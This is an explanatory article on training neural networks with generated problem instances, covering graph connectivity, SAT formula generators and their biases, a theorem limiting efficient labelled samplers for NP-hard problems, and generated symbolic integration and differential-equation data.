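# Training neural networks on generated combinatorial problems: what they learn and what limits them

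## Networks, graph problems and generated training data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. To train one, a program feeds it examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For most applications, people have to collect the examples, such as photographs, recordings or text. Combinatorial problems concern finite arrangements of separate parts, such as a route through a list of cities or a filled-in Sudoku grid. For these, a program called a generator can make the examples by drawing concrete problems at random, millions of them if needed. Each concrete problem is called an instance, and its correct answer is called the label.

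Since the mid-2010s, researchers have trained networks in this way on graph problems, logical formulas and equations. Some wanted faster solvers, while others wanted to know whether a network can learn an exact method rather than just make good guesses.

### Graphs and questions about them

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. For example, a graph might have six nodes, numbered 1 to 6, and four edges: 1–2, 2–3, 3–5 and 4–6. A path is a chain of edges from one node to another, and two nodes are connected if some path joins them. Nodes 1 and 5 are connected (through 2 and 3), while nodes 1 and 4 are not. The graph therefore has two components, {1, 2, 3, 5} and {4, 6}. The distance between two connected nodes is the number of edges on the shortest path between them, and the diameter is the largest such distance, which here is 3, between nodes 1 and 5. *Transformers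 Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses this finite definition of diameter, which is more useful here than the common textbook convention that a graph with several components has infinite diameter. A node's degree is its number of neighbours.

In a decision problem, the answer is yes or no, as in whether node 1 is connected to node 5. In a search problem, the goal is to find an object, such as a path from node 1 to node 5. In an optimisation problem, the goal is to find the best one, such as the shortest path. These differences matter for training. A yes-or-no label carries only one bit, and a random guess is right half the time. A search problem may have many correct answers. An answer to an optimisation problem can be nearly right, so it is better to grade it by how good it is than to mark it right or wrong.

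### Easy to solve, easy to check

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with instance size. The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the instance size. Connectivity is in P because a search can start at node 1, mark its neighbours, then mark their neighbours, and continue until it finds no new nodes. This search looks at each edge at most twice.

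NP contains the decision problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true or false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a formula requiring that x₁, x₂ and x₃ are neither all false nor all true. Setting x₁ to true and the other two to false satisfies it, and that assignment is the certificate. Without a certificate, the obvious method is to try all 2ⁿ assignments of the n variables, which is about a trillion for 40 variables. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses Sudoku to illustrate the same difference, since solving a puzzle can be painstaking but checking a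 finished grid takes seconds.

coNP is the mirror image, the class in which every "no" has a short certificate. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" belongs there, since one satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. Proving a "yes" means ruling out every assignment. That is quick for the four conditions (x₁ or x₂), (x₁ or not x₂), (not x₁ or x₂), (not x₁ or not x₂), which leave only four assignments to try. But nobody knows a form of short proof that works for every unsatisfiable formula, and most theorists assume there is none (NP ≠ coNP). Anyone who has to label formulas runs into this asymmetry.

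A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour through a set of cities) are both NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method, which is equivalent to P ≠ NP, but the question was still open in early December 2026.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time method for an NP-hard problem fails on some instances, but this implies nothing about the instances that a random generator typically produces. Selsam and colleagues note that modern SAT solvers handle practical formulas with millions of variables. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), points out that solvers and neural networks could work well on the problems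 people care about even if P ≠ NP. A network can therefore do well on random instances of an NP-hard problem without contradicting any theorem, because those instances may be easy.

### Transformers and graph neural networks

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and can be node numbers in a graph problem. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the network's width. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, 2025) describes how each layer updates these vectors. In a step called attention, the layer computes three new vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies token i's query by token j's key to get a relevance score, and rescales the scores so that for each i they are positive and sum to one. Token i then receives the sum of all the values, weighted by these scores. The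 layer runs several attention computations in parallel, a small network then processes each token separately, and the result goes to the next layer. The number of layers is the network's depth.

A graph neural network passes information along the edges of its input graph. Each node has a vector, which every layer updates in three steps, together known as message passing. The layer computes a message along each edge from the vectors at its two ends, combines the messages arriving at each node in a way that ignores their order (by adding them, for example), and computes the node's new vector from its old one and the combined message. After L layers, a node's vector can depend only on nodes at most L edges away. In the six-node graph, node 5 can affect node 1's vector only after three layers.

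Joshi shows that a transformer is a message-passing network on a graph in which every token is a neighbour of every other. Any token can therefore send a message to any other in one step, but the transformer has to learn from examples what an edge is, which a graph neural network has built in. *Understanding Transformer reasoning capabilities via graph algorithms* (Sanford and Fatemi, 2024) reports results consistent with this. Graph neural networks were more accurate on local tasks such as counting a node's neighbours, whether they trained on 1,000 examples or 100,000. Transformers did better on connectivity, where the relevant nodes can be far apart.

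### From a graph to a training example

To put the six-node question to a transformer, Sanford and Fatemi's scheme lists the nodes, then the edges as pairs, then the query. Leaving out the markers that separate the parts, the input is

`1 2 3 4 5 6   1 2   2 3   3 5   4 6   1 5`

The marking procedure above gives the label 1, for "yes". The network outputs a number between 0 and 1, which is read as the probability of "yes". An output of, say, 0.83 correctly predicts "yes", but training still penalises it for being below 1. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which is about 0.19 here. An output of 0.2 would have given a penalty of about 1.6 and changed the parameters more.

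Ye and colleagues use a different input, the adjacency matrix A, which has one row and one column per node. An entry is 1 if an edge joins the two nodes and 0 otherwise, except that their version also puts 1s along the diagonal. Each entry of Aᵏ, the product of k copies of A, counts the walks of k steps between two nodes, where a step may stay at the same node. For example, the entry for nodes 1 and 5 is 0 in A and A², and 1 in A³, because of the walk 1–2–3–5. Computing a high enough power of A is therefore a correct method for determining connectivity, and it uses only multiplication and addition, which networks are good at.

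Training a network on graph problems requires many graphs, which are usually generated with the Erdős–Rényi model, ER(n, p). The model takes n nodes and includes each possible edge independently with probability p. Ye and colleagues used n = 20 and p = 0.08, so each graph has about 15 of the 190 possible edges. At that density, a typical graph has one large component and a few small ones.

### Why researchers generate their data

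Generated problems are attractive partly because data is plentiful. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, observe that a generator can produce as many samples as needed, which helps with testing as well as training because a larger test set gives a more precise estimate of accuracy. The labels can also be exact, without the disagreements of human annotation. The experimenter controls the difficulty by adding nodes, removing edges, or building pairs of instances that differ in one detail and have opposite answers.

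Computing exact labels for NP-hard problems can take exponential time with known solvers, so researchers either generate instances small enough to solve (forward generation) or choose the answer first and build a problem around it (backward generation).

Generated data also makes it easy to specify what a test measures. In-distribution accuracy is measured on new instances from the generator that made the training set, and out-of-distribution accuracy on instances from any other source, such as another generator, a hand-built family or a practical application. Size generalisation is the special case in which the test instances are larger than any in training. It is especially appealing because labels are easiest to compute for small instances, while solvers are most useful on large ones.

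### Early work

The Neural Turing Machine, a network with an external memory, learned algorithmic tasks from solved examples in 2014. Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015) trained a network on combinatorial problems in *Pointer Networks*. The network output a sequence of pointers to elements of its input, so it could handle inputs of different lengths. They generated a million training examples of random points in a square for each of three tasks, including the travelling salesman problem and the convex hull (the polygon a rubber band stretched around the points would form).

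Labels were the limiting factor, because the exact method for finding the shortest tour takes on the order of 2ⁿn² steps, or about 400 million for 20 cities and nearly 3 billion billion for 50. Vinyals and colleagues used it only for up to 20 cities. For 50 cities they trained on the output of approximate algorithms, and the network trained on the weakest of these produced slightly shorter tours than the algorithm itself (6.42 against 6.46 on average). They also tested a network trained on 5 to 20 cities on larger problems. Its tours were longer than those of the best approximate algorithm by about 1% at 25 cities, 3% at 30, 13% at 40 and 32% at 50.

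Other groups soon trained networks to find good solutions to NP-hard optimisation problems, and in 2017 Palm and colleagues taught a message-passing network to solve Sudoku puzzles. In 2018 Selsam and colleagues introduced NeuroSAT, a message-passing network on a graph that links each clause of a formula (a group of variables or negated variables, at least one of which must be true) to its members. Its only training signal was one bit per formula, indicating whether the formula was satisfiable. Because the network might have inferred the answer from crude statistics, they generated the formulas in pairs, one satisfiable and one not, that differed in a single negation. After training on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, NeuroSAT classified 85% of new 40-variable formulas correctly.

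Surprisingly, the researchers could read a satisfying assignment from the network's internal state for 70% of the satisfiable formulas. On satisfiable formulas with 200 variables, the network solved under 10% in the 26 rounds of message passing used in training, and 25% when run for four times as many rounds. It never rivalled ordinary SAT solvers, and the researchers acknowledged that they saw no obvious way to make it do so. By 2020, training on generated problems had been extended to symbolic integration.

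### Representation, training and testing

People often take an answer to one of three questions as an answer to another: whether a given network can represent a correct method, whether training finds that method if it can, and whether the test would reveal it if training found something else. Connectivity is a good example of a problem where the answers differ.

Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can decide connectivity on every graph of diameter up to 3ᴸ by computing powers of the adjacency matrix, so two layers are enough for diameter nine. They then trained ordinary two-layer transformers on ER(20, 0.08) graphs and counted a graph as correct only if the network was right about every pair of nodes. Accuracy was almost perfect on new graphs from the same generator. It fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, where connected nodes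 are at most nine edges apart. Extra layers and a long search over training settings did not help.

These two-chain graphs are all the same graph with the nodes renumbered, so one systematic mistake is enough to produce the score of zero, and the score does not measure how many pairs the network got wrong. But a network that computed matrix powers would not have made such a mistake.

Their analysis of the simplified model suggests that it instead learns a shortcut, predicting that two nodes are connected when both have high degree. This usually works on Erdős–Rényi graphs, because nodes with many neighbours are mostly in the one large component, but it doesn't help on two identical chains. It also fails on the six-node graph, where nodes 1, 4 and 5 each have exactly one neighbour. A rule that uses only degrees must give the same answer for the pair 1 and 5 as for the pair 1 and 4, but only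 one of those pairs is connected.

The same pattern appears outside graphs. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) used logic problems that the language model BERT was known to be able to solve perfectly with the right parameters. Trained BERT models scored near 100% on test problems from the training distribution but failed on other distributions over the same set of problems. Yehuda and colleagues trained a network on an NP-complete question about database queries. It reached 94.2% accuracy on test instances from their own generator, but its accuracy was lower on two test sets built in other ways.

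The three questions also call for different fixes. If the network cannot represent the method, it needs more layers or a different design, and more data will not help. If it can represent the method but training settles on a shortcut, the natural fix is to change the training examples. A weak test hides both problems, and so can the choice of score. When Vinyals and colleagues gave their convex hull network 500 points, ten times the most it had trained on, its polygons covered 99.2% of the true area, but only 1.3% of them were the correct hull.

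## Producing problems with known answers, and which problems this leaves out

A program can generate a random formula in well under a millisecond, but deciding whether the formula is satisfiable can take far longer, and supervised training needs that answer for every formula. Researchers get the answers by running a solver on each formula (forward generation), by choosing an answer first and building a formula to match it (backward generation), or by rewriting a few solved formulas in ways that cannot change their answers. The fast methods leave some formulas out, and Yehuda and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable if NP ≠ coNP.

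### Labelling with a solver

The usual test bed is random 3-SAT, in which every clause has three literals (variables or their negations). For each clause, the generator picks three different variables and negates each with probability one half. A solver then finds a satisfying assignment or proves that none exists, so the label is exact. The generator chooses the formula without regard to the answer.

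The number of clauses determines how many of these formulas are satisfiable. A clause has eight possible patterns of negation, and a fixed assignment makes all three literals false in only one of them, so it satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8. Since there are 2ⁿ assignments, a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ satisfying assignments on average. This average falls below one when m exceeds about 5.19n, and well beyond that point almost every formula is unsatisfiable. Large formulas switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable sooner, at about 4.27 clauses per variable. The average is still above one there because a minority of formulas have very many solutions. The switch is so sharp that researchers call it a phase transition.

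Generating formulas without regard to the transition produces a lopsided training set. With three clauses per variable, a network that always answered "yes" would almost always be right. *G4SATBench* (Li, Guo and Si, 2023), a benchmark for graph neural networks on satisfiability, therefore sets the number of clauses with the empirical formula m = 4.258n + 58.26n^(−2/3), which approximates the point where half of the formulas are satisfiable. This gives 55 clauses for 10 variables, 175 for 40 and 853 for 200. At 40 variables and 175 clauses, the average formula has about 78 satisfying assignments, although roughly half of the formulas have none. The benchmark uses a similar method for cliques, which are groups of k nodes with an edge between every two, by choosing the edge probability that makes the expected number of such groups equal to one.

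Balanced labels do not stop a network from using crude statistics, such as the number of clauses or how often each variable appears. The paired formulas that Selsam and colleagues used to train NeuroSAT remove most of these cues. Their generator adds random clauses one at a time, calling the solver MiniSat after each, until the formula becomes unsatisfiable. Any assignment that satisfied the formula before the last clause was added must make every literal in that clause false, since otherwise the formula would still be satisfiable. Negating one literal in the last clause therefore makes the clause true under that assignment. This produces one unsatisfiable and one satisfiable formula with the same variables and the same number of clauses. At 40 variables, they differ only in whether one literal, out of about a thousand, is negated.

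How well a network seems to do depends heavily on the generator. Li and colleagues retrained the NeuroSAT architecture separately on several kinds of formula with up to about 200 variables. It correctly classified 78.0% of the paired formulas, 84.9% of the 3-SAT formulas at the phase transition, and 99.6% of formulas that imitate the clustered structure of industrial problems.

Forward generation is slow because the solver's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables near the phase transition. In *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction*, Gal, Ascher and Haber (2026) measured how long it takes to produce a pair of 3-SAT formulas, one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable, with the modern solver CaDiCaL. The median was 9 milliseconds at 100 variables, 66 at 150, 525 at 200 and 4,080 at 250, so every 50 extra variables multiplied the time by seven or eight. At 250 variables,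 80,000 pairs (the size of a G4SATBench training set) would take one processor almost four days. If this trend continued, a single pair at 500 variables would take more than a day.

Optimisation problems can take even longer to solve. *MIP-GNN* (Khalil, Morris and Lodi, 2022) describes a network trained to guide solvers for problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The researchers ran a solver for 60 minutes on each instance to collect near-optimal solutions for training.

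### Starting from the answer

The simplest backward generator for satisfiability draws an assignment at random, then draws random clauses and keeps only those that the assignment satisfies. Researchers call the hidden assignment a planted solution. The generator needs no solver, and it can produce every satisfiable formula because each has a satisfying assignment that the generator could have drawn first.

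Planting a solution does not produce all satisfiable formulas equally often. A formula with a thousand satisfying assignments can be generated from any of them, so it appears a thousand times as often as a formula of the same size with only one.

Planting a solution also creates an imbalance in how often each variable is negated. Of the eight patterns of negation in a three-literal clause, the generator rejects the one that makes every literal false under the planted solution. The other seven contain 21 literals, 12 of them true, so each literal is true with probability 4/7, or about 57%. Near the phase transition, a variable appears in about 13 clauses. Guessing that it is true if most of those appearances are without a negation, and false otherwise, gives the planted value roughly 70% of the time. If the unsatisfiable formulas in the training set lack this imbalance, a network can learn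 to answer "satisfiable" whenever the imbalance is present.

Achlioptas, Jia and Moore published a remedy in 2005 that hides two opposite assignments at once. The generator requires every clause to have at least one true and one false literal, which leaves six possible patterns, in which 9 of the 18 literals are true. True literals are therefore no longer in the majority, but the formulas are still unusual because they always have two exactly opposite solutions.

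To produce a problem whose answer is known to be "no", the generator has to plant a contradiction. Selsam and colleagues tried this in a second experiment, in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three contradictory sets of three to nine clauses. The matching satisfiable formula contained the same set with one sign changed. The architecture that had reached 85% accuracy on the original pairs now reached 100%. It had apparently learned to recognise the three planted sets, and they saw no evidence that it could prove unsatisfiability in general.

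Gal and colleagues designed a generator that plants both kinds of answer without calling a solver, while imitating the statistics of a chosen benchmark. They call a clause's surplus of true literals its slack, so a clause with exactly one true literal has slack 0 and a clause with three has slack 2. For a satisfiable formula, the generator draws a hidden assignment and then builds each clause as follows:

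1. It draws the clause's length and variables, following the benchmark's frequencies.
2. It draws a slack value s from the values measured on the benchmark's satisfiable formulas.
3. It chooses the signs so that exactly s + 1 literals are true under the hidden assignment.

Suppose the hidden assignment makes x₁ true, x₂ false and x₃ true, and the generator draws a slack of 1 for a clause on these variables. Two of its literals must then be true and one false, so the clause could be (x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃).

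To make an unsatisfiable formula, the generator picks a few variables and includes a clause for every possible pattern of signs on them. With two variables, these are the four conditions from the previous section's example of a quick contradiction. Three variables give eight clauses, and any assignment violates exactly one of them. The generator then adds filler clauses, again with slack values drawn from the benchmark, until the formula has the required length. Extra clauses cannot make an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, so the label is certain to be correct.

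The method took about 9 milliseconds per pair at 250 variables, 438 times faster than CaDiCaL. Up to 50 variables, it was only 1.2 times faster, so it saves little time on the small formulas that most experiments use.

A graph neural network trained on 10,000 formulas generated this way classified 64.0% of G4SATBench's easy 3-SAT formulas correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The test set had 200 formulas, so the margin of error is about seven points either way. When the researchers planted solutions and contradictions without matching the benchmark's statistics, accuracy stayed close to 50% regardless of how much data they used. Li and colleagues had reached 94% to 96% on easy 3-SAT formulas, but they trained on 80,000 pairs labelled by a solver, so the gap reflects the amount of data as well as its quality.

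Gal and colleagues also added 40,000 generated formulas to the benchmark's own training set and had the network predict assignments. On easy satisfiable formulas, the share of clauses that these assignments satisfied rose from 94.3% to 95.1%. A random assignment satisfies 87.5%. The network is still far from solving the formulas, since at 95.1% a formula with 175 clauses has eight or nine violated clauses.

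One likely reason for the modest accuracy is the planted contradiction. Every unsatisfiable formula in the generated data contains three variables that appear together in all eight patterns of signs, and no satisfiable formula does. Such triples are extremely rare in random 3-SAT at the phase transition. A network could label the whole generated set perfectly by looking for them, but it would then miss almost every unsatisfiable formula in the benchmark. Matching the slack values does not fix this, because the researchers measured the match only on the filler clauses. They warn that a network may overfit to regularities of the generation algorithm.

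Backward generation is most convenient when a routine calculation turns the answer into a problem. For example, differentiating a random function gives an integration problem with a known solution. Researchers have also chosen a proof of stability first, then built a dynamical system to fit it.

### Rewriting solved instances

Another option is to solve a small set of problems and make many variants of each that keep the same answer. Selsam and colleagues list several changes that cannot affect satisfiability: renaming the variables, reordering the clauses or the literals within a clause, and swapping a variable with its negation throughout the formula. For a formula with 40 variables, renaming and swapping alone give up to 40! × 2⁴⁰ versions (about 9 × 10⁵⁹).

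These versions can help a transformer that reads the formula as a sequence, because it has to learn from examples that they are equivalent. They add nothing for NeuroSAT, which treats them as the same input by design.

A rewrite has to change the formula's structure to give such a network something new. One way to do this without changing the answer is to add a clause that the existing clauses imply. For example, (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) together imply (x₂ or x₃), because if x₁ is false then x₂ must be true, and if x₁ is true then x₃ must be true. Adding the third clause therefore leaves the set of solutions unchanged. Deleting clauses from a satisfiable formula or adding them to an unsatisfiable one also preserves the answer, but a network trained only on formulas made this way would learn to treat long formulas as unsatisfiable. Arbitrary small edits can change the answer. The two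 formulas in each of Selsam and colleagues' pairs differ by a single sign, yet only one is satisfiable.

Another problem is that new versions of a hard formula are often easy to solve. *HardCore Generation* (2024) reports that earlier neural generators either produced formulas less than 5% as hard as the originals or took many hours per formula. Its method focuses on the core of an unsatisfiable formula, a subset of clauses that is already contradictory. A careless edit can create a small new core that a solver finds almost at once, so the method uses a graph neural network to detect the core and refines the formula repeatedly. The resulting formulas took solvers about as long as the originals. Adding them to a set of industrial problems significantly improved predictions of solver runtime, which is a different task from predicting satisfiability.

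### Why a fast generator must miss some instances

Yehuda and colleagues' theorem covers every fast method of producing labelled data, including those not yet invented. They define a sampler for a decision problem as a program that uses random bits to output an instance together with its correct label. A sampler is efficient if it runs in time polynomial in the instance size, and complete if every instance has some chance of appearing.

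The proof uses the sampler's random bits as a certificate. Suppose an efficient sampler, run on a string of random bits r, outputs the instance x with the label "no". Anyone who has r can rerun the sampler and get the same output, which proves that the answer is "no" because the sampler never gives a wrong label. The sampler runs in polynomial time, so this check does too, and r is short because the sampler can read only polynomially many bits. The same argument works for "yes". Both answers therefore have short certificates on the instances the sampler can output, which places the task of classifying those instances in NP ∩ coNP.

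Finding r from x alone may be very hard, but membership in NP requires only that a certificate exists. In Gal and colleagues' generator, r determines the hidden assignment or the position of the contradiction. In a rewriting method, it determines the seed formula and the list of changes.

Now suppose that the sampler is also complete and that the problem is NP-hard. Every instance is a possible output, so the problem lies in NP ∩ coNP. Because the problem is NP-hard, a polynomial-time method can translate any problem in NP into it. Each "no" instance of the original problem becomes a "no" instance of this one, which has a short certificate, and that certificate also works for the original instance. Every problem in NP would then be in coNP, and swapping "yes" and "no" gives the converse, so NP would equal coNP. Therefore, if NP ≠ coNP, no efficient and complete sampler exists for any NP-hard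 problem.

For satisfiability, the gap is among the unsatisfiable formulas. Planting a solution can produce every satisfiable formula. But if an efficient sampler could output every unsatisfiable formula, the random bits it used to generate each one would be a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable, which the assumption rules out. Every efficient sampler must therefore miss infinitely many unsatisfiable formulas, because a programmer could add a finite number of missing ones by hand.

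The assumption is unproved, and proving it would also prove P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes the proofs Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2026 of a related algebraic conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. Complexity theorists had long regarded that conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, but proving it settles neither P ≠ NP nor NP ≠ coNP.

The instances that a sampler reaches can be much easier than the theorem guarantees. For example, a program can classify the formulas of Gal and colleagues in polynomial time by scanning for the eight planted clauses. Yehuda and colleagues give an extreme case, an artificial language (a set of strings) for which the first bit of any efficiently sampled string shows whether the string belongs to the language.

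One way to build such a language is to start with the rule that a string belongs to it exactly when its first bit is 1, then add exceptions that samplers cannot find. The construction goes through all polynomial-time samplers in turn. If a sampler labels infinitely many strings as exceptions, the construction picks one whose membership is still undecided and makes it follow the rule, so the sampler is wrong about that string and no longer valid for the language. Between these steps, other strings are made exceptions. The finished language has infinitely many exceptions, but each valid sampler outputs only finitely many of them, so a network trained on sampled data would learn little beyond the first bit. The proof by Yehuda and colleagues illustrates how misleading sampled data can be in principle, but it does not establish that their language is NP-hard, so it does not imply that samplers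 for satisfiability are this bad.

### An experiment with database queries

Yehuda and colleagues studied conjunctive query containment to see whether ordinary generators are biased in practice. A conjunctive query retrieves everything in a database that meets a list of conditions. Query A might retrieve people who follow someone who follows them back, and query B might retrieve people who follow someone. In any database, everyone who meets A's conditions also meets B's, so A is contained in B. The certificate is a mapping from B's variables to A's that turns every condition of B into a condition of A. Deciding whether such a mapping exists is NP-complete.

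In one study, researchers solved a seed set of query pairs and enlarged it 100-fold with rewrites that preserve the label, producing 15 million samples. The trained network scored 94.2% on a test set made the same way, but its accuracy fell on two other tests. The first used all 537,477,120 pairs of queries up to a small size, each labelled, so that no sampling method could distort the result. The second used a balanced set of hard pairs.

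This is good evidence that the 94.2% figure overstated what the network had learned, but weaker evidence for the theorem, which concerns what happens as instances grow. The researchers labelled all the small pairs, so none of these can be among the instances that are impossible to label. The bias arose because they built the data set by rewriting each seed about a hundred times, which repeated whatever was unusual about the seeds. A better generator could avoid this bias for instances of this size.

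### How much the theorem rules out

Yehuda and colleagues conclude that methods which need a dense, uniform sample of labelled instances cannot solve computationally hard problems. This conclusion is reasonable if the goal is a network that handles every instance of an NP-hard problem at large sizes. Most work on generated data has narrower aims, and the theorem is less relevant to it.

A problem in NP ∩ coNP can still be hard. One example is deciding whether a number N has a factor from 2 to k. The list of N's prime factors is a certificate for either answer, because a program can multiply the factors together and check in polynomial time that each is prime. Labelled instances are easy to make by multiplying two random primes. Yet if a network answered correctly for every k, someone could use it to find the smaller prime by repeatedly halving the range, which would break RSA, a widely used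 form of encryption. A fast sampler can therefore produce instances that nobody knows how to classify quickly.

Two recent reports are reasons for caution about using factoring as an example. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) covered speculation at the end of November that an AI company had found a much faster way to factor large numbers. The only polynomial-time method known then needed a quantum computer that nobody had built. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A fast factoring method would rule out this example, but it would not show that every problem in NP ∩ coNP is easy.

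The theorem also applies only to samplers that run in polynomial time. A generator that draws random 3-SAT formulas and waits for a solver to finish can cover every formula of a given size, but it takes exponential time on the hardest ones. This time is negligible for the 40-variable formulas that Selsam and colleagues used. If the researcher instead gives the solver a polynomial time limit and discards the formulas it does not finish, the theorem applies again. The training set then lacks the formulas that were hard for the solver, which are the ones where a learned method would be most useful.

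The theorem also requires every label to be correct, though networks can usually tolerate a few errors. A random 3-SAT formula with 40 variables and 400 clauses is satisfiable with probability below one in a hundred billion, by the formula for the average number of solutions. A generator could label all such formulas "unsatisfiable" without running a solver and almost never be wrong, even though every formula of that size could appear. This method is of limited use because it works only far above the phase transition, where a network can do well by counting clauses. It does show that the theorem concerns which instances can ever appear with a guaranteed label. The theorem doesn't estimate how often a user would encounter the missing ones.

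A network can still solve kinds of problems that its training data leaves out. Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT only on their random pairs, then tested it on formulas that encode questions about small graphs, such as whether a few colours are enough to give neighbouring nodes different colours. These formulas look quite different from the training pairs and had over two and a half times as many clauses on average. NeuroSAT found solutions to 85% of the 4,888 satisfiable ones when it ran for 512 rounds of message passing. All of these formulas were small enough for MiniSat to solve, though, so the result is little evidence of how well NeuroSAT would do on formulas that are hard to label.

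Some kinds of training don't use labels. For example, the training signal can be the number of clauses that the network's proposed assignment satisfies. A program can count these for any formula, so the generator can draw formulas from any distribution.

In other cases the user needs to solve only a sub-problem. A company that plans deliveries every day wants good answers for its own routes, not for the worst instance that anyone could construct. Khalil and colleagues cite the theorem when they discuss the limits of their training data, and recommend their method for very hard problems where past instances are available. These instances come from the application itself, so the user does not have to invent a generator that resembles it, but each instance still takes an hour to solve.

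The theorem is harder to avoid in testing. An efficient generator cannot produce a labelled test set that covers every formula, just as it cannot produce such a training set, so a high score always leaves some unsatisfiable formulas untested. If a network supplies a satisfying assignment with its "yes" answer, the assignment can be checked on any formula without a label. Checking a "no" answer without a label requires a proof, which NeuroSAT does not supply. On an unsatisfiable formula, it keeps searching for an assignment and answers "no" with low confidence for as long as it runs. It correctly classified 96% of unsatisfiable 40-variable formulas and 73% of satisfiable ones, and establishing both figures required a solver.

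## Symbolic integration and differential equations

Integrating a function symbolically means finding a formula whose derivative is that function. Differentiation needs only a few rules, which a program can apply to any formula almost instantly. Integration is much harder. A full description of the Risch algorithm, which modern methods are based on, takes more than 100 pages, and no mathematics package implements all of it. Some simple functions, such as e^(x²), have no integral in terms of the usual functions.

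This difference makes integration well suited to backward generation. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) trained a transformer on tens of millions of generated problems and reported that it outperformed Mathematica, a leading commercial package. The paper drew wide attention to the method, and other researchers soon examined how much the network had really learned.

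### Formulas as sequences

A formula has a natural tree form, with operators and functions as internal nodes and numbers or variables as leaves. In 2 + 3 × (5 + 2), the root is the first plus sign. Its children are the 2 and the multiplication sign, whose own children are the 3 and the second plus sign. Lample and Charton turn the tree into a sequence by writing each operator before its operands, a format called prefix notation:

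`+ 2 × 3 + 5 2`

Each operator takes a fixed number of operands, so the sequence determines the tree without brackets. Each integer becomes a sign followed by digits. Integration then looks like translation, with the problem as the input sequence and the integral as the output.

To draw a random formula, the generator builds a tree with up to 15 internal nodes and then fills it in. Lample and Charton make all tree shapes of a given size equally likely by counting how many trees could complete each partial tree and setting the probabilities from these counts. Simple recursive methods produce too many deep or lopsided trees. Each leaf is x or a nonzero integer from −5 to 5, and each internal node is one of four arithmetic operations or 15 functions, such as exp, log and sin. This allows about 10³⁴ formulas, so 40 million examples cover only a tiny fraction of them.

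### Three ways to generate an integral

The forward generator draws a function and integrates it with SymPy, a computer algebra system. For example, the integral of arccos x is x arccos x − √(1 − x²). If SymPy fails, the generator discards the function. Lample and Charton made 20 million examples this way.

The backward generator draws a random function as the answer and differentiates it to get the problem. For example, the answer x tan² x gives the problem tan² x + 2x tan x / cos² x. This is fast and always works, so it was used to make 40 million examples. But it rarely produces simple problems with complicated answers. The integral of x³ sin x is −x³ cos x + 3x² sin x + 6x cos x − 6 sin x, which has 15 operators, and the generator is very unlikely to draw exactly that formula.

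The third generator uses integration by parts to fill this gap. It draws two functions F and G, computes their derivatives f and g, and applies the rule

∫Fg = FG − ∫fG.

If the data set already contains the integral of fG, integration by parts gives the integral of Fg. Suppose F is x + √2 and G is tan x, so their derivatives f and g are 1 and 1/cos² x. Then fG is tan x, whose integral is −log(cos x). The generator can therefore add (x + √2)/cos² x to the data set, with the integral (x + √2) tan x + log(cos x). This method produced another 20 million examples without an external solver.

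### Building an equation from its solution

A differential equation relates an unknown function y to its derivatives, written y′, y″ and so on. A first-order equation contains only y′, and its general solution includes an arbitrary constant c. Lample and Charton's generator draws a solution containing c, then eliminates c to get the equation:

1. Draw a solution, such as y = x log(c/x).
2. Solve for c, which gives c = x e^(y/x).
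3. Differentiate both sides with respect to x. The left side becomes 0 because c is constant, which leaves e^(y/x) (1 + y′ − y/x) = 0.
4. Divide by the exponential, which is never zero, and multiply by x. The result is xy′ − y + x = 0.

The second step always works if c appears only once in the tree, because the generator can undo the operations around it one at a time. Second-order equations, which involve y″, have two constants to eliminate. For example, the generator turns y = c₁eˣ + c₂e⁻ˣ into y″ − y = 0. After eliminating one constant, it failed to eliminate the other about half the time and skipped those cases. The training set for each kind of equation had 40 million examples.

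### Training and results

Lample and Charton used an ordinary transformer with six layers and a width of 512. Larger transformers did no better. Lample and Charton removed expressions longer than 512 tokens.

The network can produce a single answer by choosing the most probable token at each step, or several answers by beam search. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial sequences at each step. A program then checks each answer by differentiating it or substituting it into the equation. When the network produces 50 answers, a problem counts as solved if any of them is correct.

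On new problems from the same generators, the network's first guess was right for 93.6% of the forward integrals, 98.4% of the backward ones and 96.8% of those generated using integration by parts. Differential equations were harder. The network solved 77.6% of first-order equations with one guess and 94.0% with 50 guesses. For second-order equations, the figures were 43.0% and 81.2%.

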